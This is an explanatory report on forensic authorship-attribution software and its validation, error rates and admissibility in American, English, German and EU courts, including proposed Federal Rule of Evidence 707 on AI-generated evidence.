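The software's answer can sway even an analyst who knows nothing about the crime. Fingerprint examiners face this problem when they search a database, because the software returns a ranked list of similar prints. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners such lists and varied the position of the correct print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down.

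A linguist's deference to the software matters because a court may treat the two as separate sources of support. Suppose a linguist working alone would correctly match 85% of true authors and wrongly match 10% of innocent people (invented figures). AdHominem's corresponding rates for reviews on the same topic were 89% and 21%. If the two made their mistakes independently, only about 2% of innocent people would be wrongly matched by both, and a match from both would have a likelihood ratio of about 36 (derived). If the linguist always adopted the software's verdict, the ratio would be 4.2, the same as for the software alone.

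Grant describes a scale by Swofford and Champod that ranks how much a forensic expert relies on an algorithm. At the lower levels, the expert forms an opinion before consulting the algorithm, which may be optional or required. In the middle, the expert sees the algorithm's output first and uses it to form an opinion. At the upper levels, the algorithm determines the conclusion, with or without human oversight. If the expert writes down an opinion before seeing the algorithm's score, any later change to match the score will be on record.

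Grant favours using stylistic and computational analysis in parallel, and expects that lawyers would usually not offer the evidence if the two disagreed. Withholding it would protect some innocent defendants but could also hide evidence that helps the defence. If the software matched the bookkeeper to the threat and the linguist thought someone else wrote it, the defence would want to know. The expert's report should include both results.

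### What the supervising expert has to do

An expert who supervises a system has five main duties in a case:

1. **Judge whether the texts suit the system.** Grant suggests asking whether one person wrote the questioned text, whether it is long enough, whether the known texts differ from it in genre or audience, and whether there are enough of them. For the bookkeeper, the expert would have to decide whether polite emails about invoices can be compared with a threat at all.
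2. **Choose the comparison texts.** They should come from the relevant population, and the expert should be ready to defend the choice.
3. **Order tests that match the case.** The test pairs should reproduce the conditions of the case, including the amount of known writing.
4. **Refuse to report a result outside the tested conditions.** Good results on longer or tidier texts do not justify an exception.
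5. **Word the conclusion so that it claims no more than the tests support.** The expert should state both hypotheses and the strength of the evidence, and avoid the word "match".

The fourth duty is stricter than it may seem, because performance can drop suddenly. van Halteren (2019), in *Benchmarking Author Recognition Systems for Forensic Application*, tested a system that counts features such as short sequences of words. With 20,000 words of known writing and 3,000 words of questioned text, its equal error rate was about 7.5%. The rates for a single questioned passage of 125 words, about the length of the threat, were much worse:

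| Known writing by the candidate | Equal error rate, first run | Equal error rate, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 words | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| 1,250 words | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| 875 words | 32.4% | 40.9% |
| 500 words | 45.9% | 48.3% |
| 250 words | 50.9% | 45.2% |

The two runs differed only in which known passages the system used. Halving the known writing from 2,500 words made little difference, but cutting it from 1,250 words to 875 raised the error rate by 9 percentage points in one run and 15 in the other. With 500 words or fewer, the system was close to guessing. An expert who had tested a system only with 1,250 words could not safely assume that 875 would be enough. Forty emails of 120 words each would provide well over the word count in the top row, but even a 23% error rate implies a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3 (derived). These texts came from a general collection of British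 writing, so a real threat could be harder to attribute.

Even a well-tested number is hard to report clearly. Grant cites research in which judges and forensic scientists both understood likelihood ratios poorly. In other experiments, people acting as jurors sometimes treated weak evidence of guilt as if it pointed to innocence, and did so less when they saw a number instead of a verbal phrase. An expert could therefore say that the result is about three times as probable if the bookkeeper wrote the threat as if another former employee did. The expert should add that this is weak support and state how often the same procedure gave a ratio at least that high for texts by different people.

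### Test the method or rely on the linguist?

Juola, in *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, argues that the field should test methods instead of practitioners, automate where practical to reduce human error, and have third parties do the testing outside any dispute. One of Juola's examples is Paul Ceglia's lawsuit claiming part ownership of Facebook, which relied on emails supposedly by Mark Zuckerberg. A linguist compared the emails with Zuckerberg's known writing on eleven features, found differences on nine and concluded that Zuckerberg had not written the emails. Juola found it unclear why the linguist had picked those eleven features or how significant nine differences were.

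Ainsworth and Juola argue in *Who Wrote This?* that validity tests and measured error rates are the best guarantee of reliability. Chaski, Holness and Harris (2015), in *Comparing Statistical and Machine Learning Techniques in Author Identification and Verification*, want that testing to be independent of litigation. Solan adds that expert witnesses have a built-in conflict of interest, because the side that hires them wants a useful opinion. A method that gives the same answer whoever runs it reduces the effect of that conflict.

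An expert still has to judge whether the error rates of automated tests can be combined. Juola calculates that if one test has a 30% error rate, two independent tests will both be wrong 9% of the time and three will all be wrong 2.7% of the time. But tests on the same two texts are rarely independent. If the bookkeeper and the real writer both discuss the charity's manager, the shared subject could make their texts look similar in counts of words, phrases and characters.

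A linguist can also notice problems that more accurate software would not fix, such as a wrong assumption about how a text was written. After an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos, Russia's experts used authorship analysis to argue that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of the sections in the award. Coulthard and Grant, who advised the other side, objected that the analysis assumed a single author for each section, although several people often draft and revise a legal judgment. The Hague Court of Appeal agreed in 2020 that this assumption was a problem.

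Grant's other argument for using a linguist is that a court has to be able to examine how an expert reached a conclusion. In a 2013 dispute over a will, an English judge dismissed a heavily computational analysis, partly because the expert could not explain its result. An explanation makes a conclusion easier to challenge, but a linguist can explain a mistaken conclusion as fluently as a correct one, and the explanation does not show how often such conclusions are right.

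The two positions are closer than they first appear, because under both, researchers would test the whole procedure, including the human decisions. Juola accepts that researchers can test even intuitive analysis, provided that the analysts can describe their approach and carry it out. Grant wants groups of linguists to test written protocols for particular problems, such as emails of 50 to 250 words.

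Researchers still need to test whether linguists improve a system's answers by overruling them. Until someone does, an expert who changes a calibrated likelihood ratio from 3 to 30 because of a striking phrase is replacing a tested figure with an untested one. The expert should still be free to reject the result, for instance after finding that it depends on a copied invoice template. If the protocol specifies how to remove such passages, the analyst can remove them, run the comparison again and report both results.

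## Would a court admit the result?

A linguist who follows a tested protocol still has to persuade a judge to let the jury hear the result. In the United States, the judge applies one of two tests, depending on the court.

### From general acceptance to Rule 702

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector. The court required that a scientific method be generally accepted in its field. New York, Illinois and several other states still use versions of this test.

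At a Frye hearing on authorship software, much would depend on which experts the judge counted as the field. Many computer scientists accept that a neural network can compare writing styles, but forensic linguists have no agreed way of validating one for casework. The judge would also have to ask what the field accepts, because researchers can accept that a network sorts product reviews well without accepting that it can identify the writer of a threat.

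The Supreme Court replaced Frye for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Since then, federal judges have had to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. The National Academies list the factors judges consider: whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. General acceptance is now only one factor, and a method can pass without satisfying every factor.

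*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to technical and experience-based expertise, which matters for linguists who describe their work as a skill and not a science. In *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, Chaski (2013) describes a California case, *In re Masters*, where the court admitted stylistic testimony without a Frye hearing because the side offering it argued that the method was not scientific. That argument would not avoid the reliability test in federal court.

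Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence turns these decisions into a list of requirements. The expert must be qualified, and the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has stated that the side offering the expert must show that the expert and the testimony more likely than not meet these requirements. Before then, some courts left their doubts to the jury, for instance by admitting an expert they considered barely qualified and letting the jury decide how much weight to give the testimony.

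"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. It does not mean that a method passes if it is right 51% of the time, and it does not refer to the probability that the bookkeeper wrote the threat.

The official note on the 2023 amendment says that forensic experts in particular should not claim complete certainty for a subjective method, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. It also says that experts may only make claims about the weight of a match that a reliable use of the method can support.

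### Would a network trained on reviews pass?

Suppose the prosecution offers a linguist who ran AdHominem on the threat and the bookkeeper's emails. The network does best on the first factor, testing, because its developers tested it on tens of thousands of pairs with known answers. Most linguists have not been tested that extensively. But the pairs were product reviews. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. The gap between reviews and a threat is too wide in this sense, since similar systems have fallen to near chance on unfamiliar kinds of text.

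The error rate has the same weakness. AdHominem wrongly matched about a fifth of the review pairs by different authors on the same topic, and its error rate on threats is unknown. Daubert sets no maximum error rate, so a judge could admit a method with a high one if the jury heard the figure. A judge can hardly admit a method on that basis when the only available figure is for a different task.

Peer review gives the prosecution limited help. The developers published AdHominem at a scientific conference, whose reviewers would have judged it as a contribution to computer science, not as evidence in a criminal trial. Its 2020 contest win is also a form of outside scrutiny, but the contest used fan fiction.

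The network is weakest on standards. Its software applies the same threshold to every pair, but no standard specifies which emails to use, whether to join them, what to remove from them or how many runs to make. Two analysts could follow the published instructions exactly and still get different answers. The network also lacks general acceptance for casework, although researchers widely accept the underlying technique.

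A judge who applies Rule 702 as amended should therefore exclude AdHominem's result on the threat. A judge might admit the result of a calibrated system if its laboratory had validated it on short, hostile messages and polite work emails by enough writers. Even then, two judges could reach opposite rulings on the same software and both rulings could stand, because appeal courts overturn a trial judge's decision on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion.

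### What courts have done with authorship evidence

The best-known American ruling is *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), from a federal court in New Jersey. The prosecution's expert was James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had compared the defendant's known writing with questioned texts. Judge William Bassler found that neither Fitzgerald nor the government could give an error rate, say how much writing the method needed or point to any meaningful peer review. The field also had no recognised way of certifying its experts.

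Bassler therefore barred Fitzgerald from saying who had written the questioned texts, but allowed testimony on similarities between the documents and how common each feature was in Fitzgerald's experience. The National Academies list the case as one in which a court admitted pattern evidence with limits.

The weakness of this compromise is that a list of shared habits from an FBI agent points the jury towards one conclusion, whether or not the agent states it. Chaski objects that Bassler accepted Fitzgerald's judgement of how rare a feature was, although nobody had tested that either. One of Fitzgerald's features was the spelling "don;t", which appeared only in typed documents. Chaski attributes it to a common mistake by novice typists, who do not press the shift key for an apostrophe. The defence called no linguist, so Bassler heard none of the published criticism of the method.

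The table shows how other American courts have ruled, according to Chaski.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarolia v. Osborne*, Maryland, 1998 | Chaski's grammar-based software | Admitted without limits |
| *Greene v. Dalton*, Washington, DC, 2001 | Chaski's software | Admitted without limits |
| *People v. Flinner*, California, 2003 | Stylistic analysis | Excluded |
| *Padiyar v. Yeshiva University*, New York, 2006 | Stylistic analysis | Excluded |
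| *Arsenault-Gibson v. Dixon*, Georgia, 2008 | Chaski's software | Admitted without limits |
| *United States v. Zajac*, Utah, 2010 | Stylistic analysis | Admitted, but no opinion on authorship |
| *United States v. Fresenius*, Texas, 2010 | Word-counting software | Excluded |
| *State v. McGuire*, New Jersey, 2011 | Stylistic analysis | Admitted, but no opinion on authorship |

All three unrestricted rulings in the table are unpublished and concern Chaski's own method, and no opposing expert testified in any of the cases. They show that a judge can be persuaded when nobody argues the other side, not that courts trust software more than linguists. The evidence in the Maryland case was also unusually strong. Only five engineers could have written the anonymous document, and it misused "a" and "the" in a way typical of people whose first language has no articles. The one engineer whom the software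 could not rule out was a native speaker of Gujarati, which has no articles.

*Fresenius* is the closest precedent for evidence from a neural network. A professor of computational linguistics used a statistical model of word choice to analyse who wrote certain medical records. The judge acknowledged the professor's impressive credentials but excluded the testimony, because the professor claimed the method was 100% accurate and could offer no error rate or verification. A laboratory that published its error rates would avoid this particular failure.

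The Van Wyk compromise would be hard to apply to a neural network. A linguist can describe shared spellings without giving an opinion on authorship, but without AdHominem's result the jury would have little left to hear. LambdaG fits the compromise better because its score can be traced to particular phrases.

The use of CUSUM in English courts in the 1990s shows the risk of admitting a method before testing it. Defence teams used the technique, which is based on sentence length and short words, in the 1991 appeal of Thomas McCrossen and in several later criminal cases. Researchers then discredited it, and in a televised test it failed to distinguish the writing of a convicted criminal from that of England's Lord Chief Justice. CUSUM would have met some of the conditions that lawyers look for, since it was a fixed procedure that produced numbers and a chart to show the jury, but its promoters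 had not shown that it could tell writers apart.

### Is authorship analysis a model for other forensic sciences?

Janet Ainsworth and Patrick Juola argue in *Who Wrote This?* that authorship attribution can show other forensic fields how to test validity and measure error rates, the two Daubert factors they value most. Their argument fits the research, where contests like PAN have regularly tested competing programs on the same problems with hidden answers since about 2011. Few pattern-comparison fields do this. The argument may not fit casework, because most of those contests used texts chosen for convenience rather than the kinds that come up in investigations.

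Chaski asks for more, setting ten conditions. Researchers must develop and test a method outside litigation, on texts that resemble those in real cases and whose authorship they have verified. They must establish how accuracy changes with the amount of data, check whether errors build up when they combine techniques, and make the method repeatable. The method must also belong to a recognised academic specialty, use techniques that the specialty accepts, and have uses outside the courtroom.

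Several of these conditions expose problems that the Daubert factors can miss. Chaski objects to text collected from the web because a screen name does not prove who wrote it. AdHominem's developers treated each Amazon account as one author, but a couple may share an account. Some of the "same author" pairs may therefore be by two people, and telling them apart would be counted as an error. The opposite problem, one reviewer with two accounts, should matter less because random pairing among so many accounts would rarely bring the two together.

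Chaski also rejects cleaning texts before analysis, for example by correcting spellings or removing extra spaces, because this can destroy evidence of authorship. Her position conflicts with the advice to strip out signatures and invoice templates, unless the analyst removes only passages that someone else wrote and leaves the suspect's own words unchanged.

Her own test data are closer to casework than reviews are. Students at two colleges wrote on ten set topics, including a product complaint, a love letter and a threat to someone who had hurt them. Ten of these students, with about 2,000 words each, formed 45 possible pairs. For each pair, the test was whether a statistical procedure could assign each text to the right writer.

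| Features used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three measures of punctuation, all entered together | 79.8% |
| The same three, with the procedure choosing which to use | 85.9% |
| Punctuation and types of phrase | 90.6% |
| Punctuation, types of phrase and average word length | 95% |

These results do not meet PCAST's conditions either. The developer ran the tests herself, using only ten writers. Chaski also improved the procedure in stages on the same ten people, so the final 95% probably overstates its accuracy, although she held out each text in turn when scoring. Accuracy varied widely between pairs of writers, which the averages do not show. Using punctuation alone, the procedure separated one pair perfectly and did no better than chance on another.

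The method also needs at least two suspects and about 2,000 words from each, so an analyst could not use it with the bookkeeper as the sole suspect. If it cannot tell the suspects' known writings apart with at least about 80% accuracy, the analyst must stop and not apply it to the questioned text. Other protocols could include the same rule.

Chaski says that programs written by computer scientists around 2013, including Juola's, still needed testing on verified and realistic texts. Her affiliation with the company ALIAS Technology indicates a commercial interest in her own approach, but her criticism holds for networks trained on reviews. Authorship analysis sets a good example in how it runs tests, but so far not in how it chooses the texts to test on.

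### When a program reaches the conclusion

The law of expert evidence assumes that the expert is a person lawyers can question. The 2025 manual for federal judges ends with a section on machine-generated conclusions, which the National Academies wrote to explain the disputes rather than settle them. Among tools that generate such conclusions, courts have the most experience with software that interprets DNA mixtures.

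STRmix and TrueAllele gave conflicting results in the New York State prosecution of Oral Nicholas Hillary, who was accused of killing a 12-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips, in 2011. STRmix gave statistical support for the presence of Hillary's DNA in material from under the boy's fingernails, but TrueAllele did not. In August 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the State Police laboratory that had processed the sample had not done its own validation of the program. The judge acquitted Hillary the following month, after a trial without a jury.

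Each program had published studies behind it, but the court wanted evidence that the program worked on data from that laboratory. It could exclude the result without deciding which program was right. By the same reasoning, a police laboratory using AdHominem would still have to test its own procedure, despite the program's published error rates. Programs are also likely to disagree often in authorship cases. LUAR and LambdaG work so differently that a laboratory could run both and report whichever result helped its client, unless the protocol named the program in advance and required the expert to disclose every run.

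Courts have been more receptive to DNA software with a longer record. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a judge who had excluded STRmix, and held that peer-reviewed articles could count even though the program's developers had written many of them. That is less demanding than PCAST's condition that people with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the tests. A court might therefore accept a developer's own study of an authorship network even if the study did not meet PCAST's condition.

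#### Source code and training data

Defendants have also asked to inspect the programs. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to TrueAllele's source code. But in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court held that scientists generally accepted TrueAllele and that the defendant had no constitutional right to question the code as if it were a witness.

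AdHominem's developers published their source code, but the code only describes how to build and train the network. The network's result depends on the parameters that training produced. To reproduce that result, the defence would need the exact parameters, the settings and the cleaned texts. It would also need the calibration and validation data to see whether the writers in those data resemble the defendant. The training data matter too, because the error rates for unfamiliar writers would not apply if the defendant's own reviews were included.

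A basic check on software is whether it gives the same output twice for the same input, and some software fails it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check a calculation of losses. The court asked Copilot the same question on three of its own computers and got three slightly different figures. It ruled that parties must disclose when evidence they offer was generated by AI, and that such evidence may need a Frye hearing.

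#### Hearsay and confrontation

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made out of court that a party offers as proof that it is true. American courts exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The federal definition covers only statements by a person, so in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) a federal appeals court held that a location marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay. A similarity score from LUAR would presumably not be hearsay either.

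This leaves a possible gap when no expert testifies. Suppose a detective pastes the threat and the bookkeeper's emails into a chatbot and tells the jury that it answered "same author". The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely forbids such testimony (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so the detective could repeat the chatbot's answer only under one of the hearsay exceptions, as if a neighbour had given it.

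The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, doubts that the hearsay rule is the right tool for machine output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. This objection is weaker than it looks, since the hearsay rule already covers witnesses who have died and can't be cross-examined. It excludes their statements unless there is some other reason to trust them. Bellin's proposal would barely affect a linguist who testifies about software, because experts may rely on inadmissible information if others in their field would reasonably do so.

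Criminal defendants also have a Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not relay an absent analyst's statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such statements without telling the jury about them, and the committee reports that most have said no.

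This could complicate Grant's arrangement of a separate case manager and analyst. If the analyst's opinion depends on the manager's written account of where the emails came from, the prosecution may have to call the manager as well. The laboratory need not drop the arrangement, but it should plan for both to testify.

### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which had been studying AI evidence since 2023, drafted a new rule with witnesses like the detective with a chatbot in mind. It worried that a party could avoid Rule 702 by offering a program's output directly or through someone who had only run the program. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2025) recommended publishing the draft, Rule 707, for comment. The vote was 8 to 1, with the Justice Department against, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a summary by the law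 firm Proskauer. The draft applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

Public comment on the proposed rule ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and opinions differed sharply. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, arguing in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a former federal judge and a specialist in electronic evidence, wrote in support after seeing how many comments were negative. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

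The Justice Department opposed the draft, arguing that existing rules already covered AI evidence and that the new one was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free enterprise, shared the rule's aims but opposed the draft because it feared the wording would encourage unreliable evidence. Setting out how to offer machine output without an expert might suggest that doing so was normal. A hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records another concern, that a judge might have to assess the same program under both Rule 707 and Rule 702 if an expert also testified.

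Most commenters also thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence, which it defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The definition would certainly cover AdHominem and probably LambdaG, which is also a statistical model that makes predictions.

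Under the redraft, the side offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would also be entitled to reasonable notice.

The explanatory note to the redraft is more useful to a forensic linguist than the rule itself, because it lists what a judge should examine:

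- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing side have access to it;
- whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why it works.

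AdHominem would do well on access and badly on the first two points. Under the note's approach, a judge should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. If courts adopted this approach, a network's 512 unreadable numbers would not by themselves make its result inadmissible, and the case for admitting it would rest almost entirely on validation.

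The committee also has a companion draft on fabricated evidence, Rule 901(c), which might affect authorship disputes. The bookkeeper, for example, might argue that someone used a chatbot to imitate his emails. Today the prosecution needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a message is genuine. Under the draft, if the defendant produced evidence of AI fabrication, not just an accusation, the prosecution would have to show that the message was more likely than not genuine. The committee has put this rule on hold as well, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered such a challenge.

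#### Where the proposal stands

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redrafted Rule 707 for another round of comments. It preferred to consult specialists in technology and law first, to refine the text and find out whether the courts need a rule at all. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it would take more than three years for any version to take effect.

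The committee arranged the consultation as a symposium in October 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* has the official notice of its meeting that month. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, raised the good question of whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine, even if the evidence is reliable enough to admit.

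The outlook for proposed Rule 707 is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concern about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. The committee approves each meeting's minutes at the next one, so approved minutes of the October discussion are not due until the next meeting, normally in the spring. Rule 707 is not law. A linguist who testifies about an authorship program in federal court still has to satisfy Rule 702, and would have to even if Rule 707 were adopted.

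### Leads and proof

All these rules govern what a jury hears. Police can use authorship software much earlier, to decide whom to investigate, and American evidence rules mostly do not apply at that stage. They do not bind a judge issuing a search warrant or a grand jury deciding whether to bring charges. In the Unabomber case, similarities between the manifesto and letters supplied by Theodore Kaczynski's family helped the FBI get a warrant to search his cabin. Agents found bomb parts there, which were far stronger evidence than any comparison of wording.

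A weak method can provide reasonable leads if investigators treat its output as a reason to look further. Suppose the police ran AdHominem on texts by 1,000 people, one of whom wrote the threat. At the confident error rate for reviews on the same topic, they could expect to flag one or two innocent people, and would flag the writer only about one time in seven (derived). Checking one or two people's login records and movements takes little effort, but arresting them on the basis of the result would be indefensible.

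Investigators tend to start treating leads as proof, as has happened with facial recognition. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter and a witness then picked the photograph out of a line-up. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police may not make an arrest on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

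In an authorship case, a linguist who knew that the software had picked out the bookkeeper might be in the same position as the witness. Investigators should seek confirmation from a different kind of evidence, such as the device that sent the email. If the linguist does compare the texts for trial, the prosecution should disclose the original search, including how many people the software examined and who else it flagged. Otherwise the jury could think the software had tested only one suspect, when it had picked the best match among 1,000 people.

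### England and Wales, Germany and the European Union

English criminal courts now apply a test similar to Daubert. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a statutory reliability test for expert evidence. The government declined to legislate, and judges put much of the Commission's list of factors into practice directions instead. A judge may consider the validity of the method, the quality of the data behind an opinion, the margin of uncertainty and whether other experts have reviewed the material. The Criminal Procedure Rules also require an expert's report to contain the information the court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. A network tested only on reviews would face much the same objections in an English criminal court as in New Jersey.

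English courts have been less receptive to likelihood ratios. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction after a footwear examiner had used a formula to calculate the strength of a shoeprint match without explaining this to the jury. The court found the figures on how common the shoes were too uncertain for such a calculation, and confined this use of formulas to fields with a firmer statistical basis. An expert using a calibrated authorship system with a suitable database could argue that the method has such a basis, but an analyst who guessed the frequency of "alot" could not. The ruling is also in tension with the Forensic Science Regulator's October 2026 deadline for using likelihood ratios.

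English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The presumption became notorious after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software, and in 2025 the government asked for views on changing it. The presumption should carry little weight for an authorship program, which can run exactly as its developers intended and still attribute a text to the wrong person.

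In German criminal courts, the main safeguard against unreliable expert evidence is appellate review of the trial court's written reasons. The court normally chooses the expert, which removes the pressure to please the side that pays. Judges weigh the evidence freely and can refuse a request for evidence that is completely unsuitable, but they hold no separate hearing to protect a jury, since Germany has no American-style juries. The Federal Court of Justice expects the written reasons to set out the facts and reasoning behind an expert's opinion so that it can check them, though it accepts shorter explanations for standardised methods. Neural authorship comparison is far from standardised, so a judgment that merely repeated its score would be vulnerable on appeal.

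The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for those who supply and use the software, but leaves each country to decide what evidence its courts admit. The Act classes a system as high-risk if police or prosecutors use it to "evaluate the reliability of evidence" in investigating or prosecuting crimes. It is unclear whether that covers authorship software, because a program that compares the threat with the bookkeeper's emails produces new evidence rather than assessing existing evidence. The software might also fall under the category for systems that help judges research and interpret facts, which could include software that a court's own expert uses. Another category that might apply is remote biometric identification, since the Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. If a linguist calls grammar a behavioural biometric, as Nini does, a lawyer would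 have grounds to argue that this category covers a search of many people's writing.

If the Act did class the software as high-risk, its supplier would have to use training and test data that suit its purpose, state its accuracy, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Its overseers would have to be able to recognise their own tendency to defer to its output. These duties would apply when the software is used for investigative leads, which Rule 702 does not cover, as well as for trial evidence. Under the Act, they were to start applying to systems of this kind on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027.
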